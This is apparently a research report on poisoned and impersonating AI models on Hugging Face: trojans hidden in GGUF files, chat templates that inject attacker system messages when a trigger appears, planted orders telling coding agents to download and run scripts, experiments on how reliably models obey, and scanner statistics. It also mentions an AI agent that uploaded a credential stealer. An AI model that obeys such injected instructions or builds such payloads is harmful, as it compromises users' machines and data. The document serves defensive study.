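Mir2k added an 11.47 MB program, which Düzgün calls ollie. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and mine cryptocurrency. A model with nine billion parameters takes about 4.5 GB at four bits each, so the program would make such a file only about 0.25% larger. In one of the two models, the attacker put half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss the program. In the other, a Qwen-free upload based on Inkling 2 Mini, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the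 byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither antivirus nor pickle scanners flagged the files. File size may be one reason. Hugging Face says it runs every file through a malware scanner, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the documentation limits this to files under 2 GB. But a scanner could detect the extra data without examining the whole file, by calculating E from the table and comparing it with the file's length. The safetensors loader already rejects any file that its declared tensors do not fill exactly.

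The hidden program could not start unless the user copied and ran a command. Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract the program from the model file and start it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker replaced the templates again about nine hours later. The first version of the command looked for the model in one fixed folder and the second searched all of the user's folders, so the attacker was evidently still correcting the method.

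The same command at the top of every answer would make many people suspicious, but others might run it, especially if they were using the model for technical help and expected commands. Anyone who had pinned the first version would have kept the clean template but would still have had the hidden program.

The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November. Some users downloaded them before the template changed, so they had the program without the command that started it.

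### Hidden orders to coding agents

Chat templates in GGUF files are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can add its own text to a conversation. The user doesn't see the added text because the chat window shows only the original messages.

Fogel and colleagues define a poisoned template precisely. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the clean template produces, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. The poisoned template T′ produces

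T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ,

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Unless the trigger is present, the model receives the same text as before, so its answers don't reveal the change. When the trigger is present, the template adds the attacker's instruction as a system message, which developers use to set a model's rules and which models learn to treat as authoritative. Programs that run GGUF models often restrict what a template can do on the computer, but this doesn't stop the attack, because the template only has to produce text.

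An account called timdedid used this method in three models published on 21 and 22 November and aimed at people interested in security. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system directive for any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script. If the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands, the attack could succeed without the user copying anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

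ThreatRoundup also reports that all three files were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. But timdedid named one of them qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored, falsely claiming descent from a later version. Comparing the file hashes would have shown that all three were the same.

Hugging Face had disabled all five Mir2k and timdedid repositories by 29 November. That day, KIberblick found another copy still available on Ollama, a site and program for running models locally, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched that of the malicious file.

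### How reliably poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates on 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user wrote the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with and without the poisoned template and with and without the trigger. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both were present. With only one of them, it changed by less than two percentage points on average.

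| Model | Accuracy with clean template, no trigger | Accuracy with poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models gave more wrong answers than the smaller ones, probably because they follow instructions better. Their errors were also hard to notice. For example, a model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become. A few lines in a template affected hundreds of answers without changing the weights, whereas PoisonGPT's publishers had to edit the weights to plant one false fact.

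A second experiment is closer to the Mir2k attack, because the template told the model to insert a fixed web address in its answer. This worked in about 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when the model had to hide it in a comment and 67% when it had to encode it. No model produced the address in the other three conditions. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which is true only of the first two forms.

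The researchers also ran three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Results in the other three programs differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, as expected, since each program applies the template before the model processes any input.

For agents, the results varied much more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. When the attack failed on Qwen3, the model had usually focused on the user's task or run out of space while reasoning. The timdedid models, which Fogel and colleagues did not test, were from the same family as Qwen3 8B but much smaller, so they may have followed their hidden instructions less often than the headline figures suggest.

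Defences against malicious text in emails or web pages did little, because the attacker's instruction came from the template. On a second benchmark, a warning to the model cut the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

### Reading the template

A poisoned template is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights because anyone can read the template. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it with the developer's official one, so an added condition shows up as extra lines. Honest publishers also change templates, for example to fix errors or add safety rules, so a difference is only a reason to look closer. A user who doesn't need those changes can load the official template instead of the one in the file. This removes the attacker's instruction but leaves any program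 hidden after the weights.

Where the template is read also matters, because an attacker could make the repository's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in July 2025. Formats other than GGUF are affected too, since other models store the template in a separate file. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack through the tokenizer.

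A hub could inspect templates more easily than its size suggests. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across 180,000 GGUF repositories. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* had counted around 2,600 in January. If the two counts are comparable, about six new templates appeared each day, few enough for people to read. An attacker could disguise the trigger to evade an automatic search, but obscure code in a template would itself be a reason to look closer.

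The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for the models they chose to trust. The researchers later uploaded a poisoned Phi-4 model to Hugging Face, and the scanners raised no warning. Attackers have since used the method on the hub, which makes Hugging Face's position harder to defend.

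### Who may use a family's name

A hub could require the developer's permission to use names such as Qwen or Llama. This would have blocked Mir2k's first model, all the timdedid models and most of the anthfu repositories. It would also affect a far larger number of honest publishers, who use the parent model's name to tell people what they have made.

Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. A model hub that reserved the word for Meta would force these publishers to break either its rules or the licence. The requirement also helps impostors, because users have learned to expect such names from legitimate derivatives. An AI agent used one, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, for a credential stealer it uploaded.

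Individual approval would avoid this conflict but would take a great deal of work. The collection in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* had 568,496 models with a declared parent. Reviewing each for one minute would take one person about 9,500 hours, or roughly five years, and a proper check takes longer than a minute. An attacker could also do what Mir2k did and change the file after approval. Developers might refuse permission to competitors, or to people who remove safeguards, even if the files were safe. Publishers who expected a refusal could leave the parent undeclared, so fewer models would have a traceable origin.

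Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake an automatic check of descent can make, and Ritch's results show how a heavily modified model could be wrongly accused. It would be safer to show a declared parent as unconfirmed until a weight comparison or the developer supports it, and to leave the model online in the meantime.

On 22 November Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon, such as Qwen4-27B. A hub could reserve such names with little effect on honest publishers, because nobody outside the developer can normally make a derivative of a model before its release. The hub would need developers to tell it which versions exist, and the rule would not have stopped Mir2k's two working models, which used the names of models already available.

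## How often it happens and what harm is known

Mir2k's two working models were among five malicious repositories that Düzgün found on 26 November 2026, in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In April 2025, Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models after scanning 1.41 million repositories. That is about 1.5 per million repositories in Düzgün's count and 36,700 per million in Protect AI's. Most of the difference arises because Düzgün counted attacks that used particular methods, while Protect AI counted models that could run code, whatever the code was for.

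### Lookalike names

Neither count measured impersonation, but researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology looked for it in a study presented at the Internetware conference in June 2025. They compared the names of about a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and the names of datasets with those of the 100 most trending. They also searched for squatted organisation names.

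| | Examined | Lookalikes | Share the researchers considered bad | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% suspicious or harmful | 164 |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% apparently deliberate, judging from a sample | 264 |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% explicitly malicious | 14 |

The 164 models are about one in 6,200. The percentages in the table use different standards, so they don't show that datasets are more dangerous than models. A deliberately misleading name may belong to a squatter who never uploads anything harmful.

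The other 1,410 lookalike models probably include many honest derivatives, because legitimate model names are often similar. The study could also miss impersonations, because it compared models only with the 100 most popular. It would miss a fake of a two-week-old release, such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, if the original was not yet in the top 100.

### Harmful code and code that might be harmful

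In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched for harmful code, regardless of model names, in a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. Their program extracted code from model files and checked, for example, whether it collected private information and sent it to an outside server. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

They found 91 malicious models among 705,991. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras's Lambda layers. Nine datasets also had malicious loading scripts, including one that stole passwords from Chrome. About 133,000 of the model repositories were empty, so roughly one in 6,300 of those with any content was malicious. The rate of suspicious lookalikes in the Internetware study is very close to this, but only by coincidence, since many of the 91 models did not have lookalike names.

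The uploads dated from March 2022 to June 2024, and the largest shares came from the first half of 2024. Attacks may have been increasing, but Hugging Face also removes malicious models when it learns of them, so fewer of the older ones would have been left to find.

In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful payloads. The two results support each other only weakly because both teams looked for well-known techniques and probably found many of the same files.

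Protect AI's totals are larger because it also counts models whose code may be harmless. Its *Taking Security at Face Value* reported in 2024 that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models could run arbitrary code. By April 2025 the company had recorded 352,000 issues, or nearly seven for each of the 51,700 affected models. It flags such code "regardless of intent" because attackers can disguise a payload. This policy is reasonable for a company deciding which models to allow on its network, but it makes the totals a poor measure of the number of attackers.

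Such flags can be misleading. For example, Hugging Face labels Python's getattr function, which looks up part of an object by name, as unsafe because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Zhao and colleagues found getattr 3,775 times in model files and did not identify any malicious uses.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. The list includes models that are not attacks, such as YOLO11, an image-recognition model from its real developer, Ultralytics, and a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own software tests.

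Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. They also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its weakness. In 553 of them, the program left out the available protection, switched it off or used a function that had none. They stress that this does not show that anyone exploited the weakness. It does suggest that an attacker who got a malicious file into such a program would seldom encounter a safeguard.

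Düzgün's total is low partly because the search was narrow. It targeted poisoned chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files, so an ordinary malicious pickle would probably not have counted. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000. The scan also covered only models online that day, so it left out the AI agent's false Llama model, which Hugging Face had already disabled, and the game-cheat pages, which were Spaces.

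| Count | What the researchers searched | What they counted | Number | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with unsafe or suspicious features | 51,700 | 36,700 |
| Protect AI, 2024 | Over 400,000 models | Models able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | Under 8,400 |
| Internetware study, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | Lookalike names | 1,574 | 1,540 |
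| Internetware study, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | Suspicious or harmful lookalikes | About 164 | 160 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious code | 91 | 130 |
| Düzgün, 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF models online that day | 5 | 1.5 |

The table cannot show whether attacks became more or less common between 2024 and 2026, because each team counted something different. The figure of 164 is the most relevant to impersonation, but it includes models that were merely suspicious.

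### How many alarms would be real

Harmful models are rare by any of the stricter counts, which creates a problem even for a good detector. Let p be the share of models that are harmful, s the share of harmful models that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are real is then

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that 164 of 1,020,755 models are harmful. It would catch about 148 harmful models and wrongly flag about 10,206 harmless ones, so only 1.4% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one harmless model in 6,900.

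At the frequency Düzgün found, the same detector would catch four or five malicious models and raise about 32,700 false alarms. Reviewing the false alarms at five minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face's pickle scans had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false. JFrog had a reason to emphasise the problem because it was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, but the figure is plausible. If harmful models are as common as Zhao and colleagues found, 96% of a scanner's alarms would be false even if it caught 90% of harmful models and flagged only about 0.3% of harmless ones.

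More than 28,000 models had the weaker label "suspicious" at the time, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog warned that users would learn to ignore the label. JFrog (2025) also reported that its analysis found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had caught.

Checking names first would make the detector's alarms far more useful. If the same detector examined only the 1,574 lookalikes, it would still catch about 148 of the 164 suspicious or harmful ones and wrongly flag only about 14 of the other 1,410, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes that the detector works equally well on lookalikes. Checking only lookalikes would also miss any harmful model whose name doesn't resemble a famous one, but it could be a sensible starting point for a hub with few reviewers.

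### Attacks and tests by researchers

Some of the uploads in these counts were not meant to cause harm. Companies pay bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and hire red teams to test their defenses by attacking them. Either job can require a working malicious model. 5stars217, who had done both, believed in March 2024 that bounty hunters and red teams were behind "a lot of" the malicious uploads on Hugging Face.

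That was one practitioner's impression, but JFrog reached a similar view the same year, writing that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to run code. One of its examples only opened the calculator on a Mac. Protect AI listed repositories that Hugging Face's scanner had missed, and two of them were called testfirst and evil_test.

Such tests can end up in the statistics. JFrog says its count of about 100 excludes false positives, but it does not say how many uploaders were researchers. Zhao and colleagues classified demonstrations separately from harmful behaviour, but demonstrations are still one of the main categories in their total.

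Researchers may count one another's test uploads as malicious models. JFrog's team uploaded a model under the account name MustEr to show that a payload could get past Hugging Face's scanner. The team presumably also made two other models under that name. Zhao and colleagues use one of them, gpt2-elite, to illustrate how they analyze a malicious file. In 2025 JFrog itself described the other, MustEr/vgg16_light, as "containing clear malicious intent", although its code only opened the Windows calculator.

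The account star23 is harder to classify because it uploaded ten models that opened reverse shells but labelled them as research that people should not download. A similar model from another account, baller423, connected to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog let the attacker's server connect to a decoy machine full of fake passwords, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later.

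The star23 uploads look more like research than crime. But the models did connect to outside servers in Sri Lanka, Germany, Poland and elsewhere, and whoever controlled those servers could have taken over a user's machine. If Zhao and colleagues included all ten star23 models, the account supplied 11% of the malicious models they counted.

Nobody has measured what share of malicious uploads are tests, so counts of malicious uploads can't reliably exclude them. The incentive to create tests has probably grown. In October 2024 Protect AI's bounty programme began accepting reports of flaws in model files, and it had received more than 200 by the following April. But several campaigns in 2026 installed password stealers or cryptocurrency miners, which a tester would have little reason to do. It was reasonable in 2024 to think that most malicious uploads were harmless experiments, but that view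 fits these later cases poorly.

### Victims, money and downloads

There is much less evidence of harm than of attempts to cause it. The table lists the main 2026 cases in which someone misused the name of a model family or its developer.

| Case | Downloads | Evidence of victims | Money known to be taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency | More than 32,000 | Nine machines started mining together | About $5,000 |
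| False OpenAI Privacy Filter | About 244,000 | None published | None known |
| Mir2k and timdedid models | 2,428 | None published | None known |
| False Llama model built by an AI agent | Not published | Only the agent's own machine | None known |

The Qwen2 case provides the best evidence, although the nine machines Antipov describes may all belong to a single unnamed victim. The electricity and GPU time used for mining can cost more than the coins are worth, but an attacker who pays for neither can still profit. The victims may therefore have lost more than the attacker gained.

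ThreatRoundup reports no victims of the false Llama model. This is stronger evidence than usual that there were none, because the stolen data went to a Hugging Face repository, whereas most password stealers send it to a server that investigators cannot inspect.

Download counts cannot establish the number of infections because they can be inflated and don't count individual people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,488 of the 2,428 downloads to one Mir2k model, 458 to the other, and 482 to the three timdedid models combined. Since a Mir2k model did no harm unless the user ran a command, the number of infections could be anywhere from none to many hundreds.

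User reports are also ambiguous. Several people told Hugging Face that one of the star23 models contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face blocked the model. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these people were victims, but someone who had only read a scanner's warning or inspected the file could have made the same report.

The public record probably understates the harm. A person whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a model downloaded weeks earlier, and a company that does may prefer not to disclose it. The amount of unreported harm is unknown. There were probably some victims, but no large loss has been publicly traced to an impersonated model.

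### Real attacks of the PoisonGPT kind

A real attack like PoisonGPT would secretly combine edited weights with a borrowed name. All 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found contained code, and all five of Düzgün's depended on chat templates. Neither team was looking for models edited to give false information, and neither reports finding one.

The timdedid models come closest, because they used Qwen's name and a common phrase changed their behaviour. But the attacker altered the template, not the weights, and had no apparent interest in what the user believed.

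Some scanners look for a related problem, architectural backdoors, in which extra operations in a model's structure change its output when a trigger appears. Protect AI's database has a category for these. Nguyen and colleagues examined how programmers used 289 of the flagged models, and none was in that category. This is weak evidence that such backdoors are uncommon in models people use. It doesn't apply to PoisonGPT, which kept GPT-J's structure and differed only in its weights. The researchers note that the scanner doesn't cover poisoned training data either.

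Real attacks of the PoisonGPT kind may be rare. Most attackers whose motives are known wanted money, and it is hard to make money from a model that gives a false answer about the moon landing. A stolen password or an hour of cryptocurrency mining pays at once, and the attacker can see that it worked. Attackers who want to change a model's answers can do so more easily with a poisoned template than by editing its weights. People with a political aim or a particular target would be the most likely to use edited weights, but they have other ways to spread falsehoods, many of which reach more people than an obscure copy of an open model.

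Such attacks may also happen without being noticed. A malicious program has to do something on the victim's machine, such as contact a server, which a security tool may detect. An edited model only gives a wrong answer. Users are used to those from language models and would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, so they would have no reason to report the publisher.

The lack of known cases therefore proves very little. Let P be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one real case exists, and let d be the probability that somebody would have exposed it by now. If nobody has, the probability falls to

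P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a case exists, and that existing checks had a 5% chance of exposing it. If no case has been found, their estimate should fall only to about 49%. It should fall to 9% if the chance of exposure was 90%. The real chance is probably closer to 5%, because the usual scanners don't check the factual claims a model makes. Anyone who thinks such attacks are rare therefore has to base that view mainly on the attackers' incentives.

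Researchers could get better evidence by collecting the repositories that present themselves as unmodified copies of well-known models and comparing their weights with the originals. They would look for the change to a single matrix that a ROME edit leaves.
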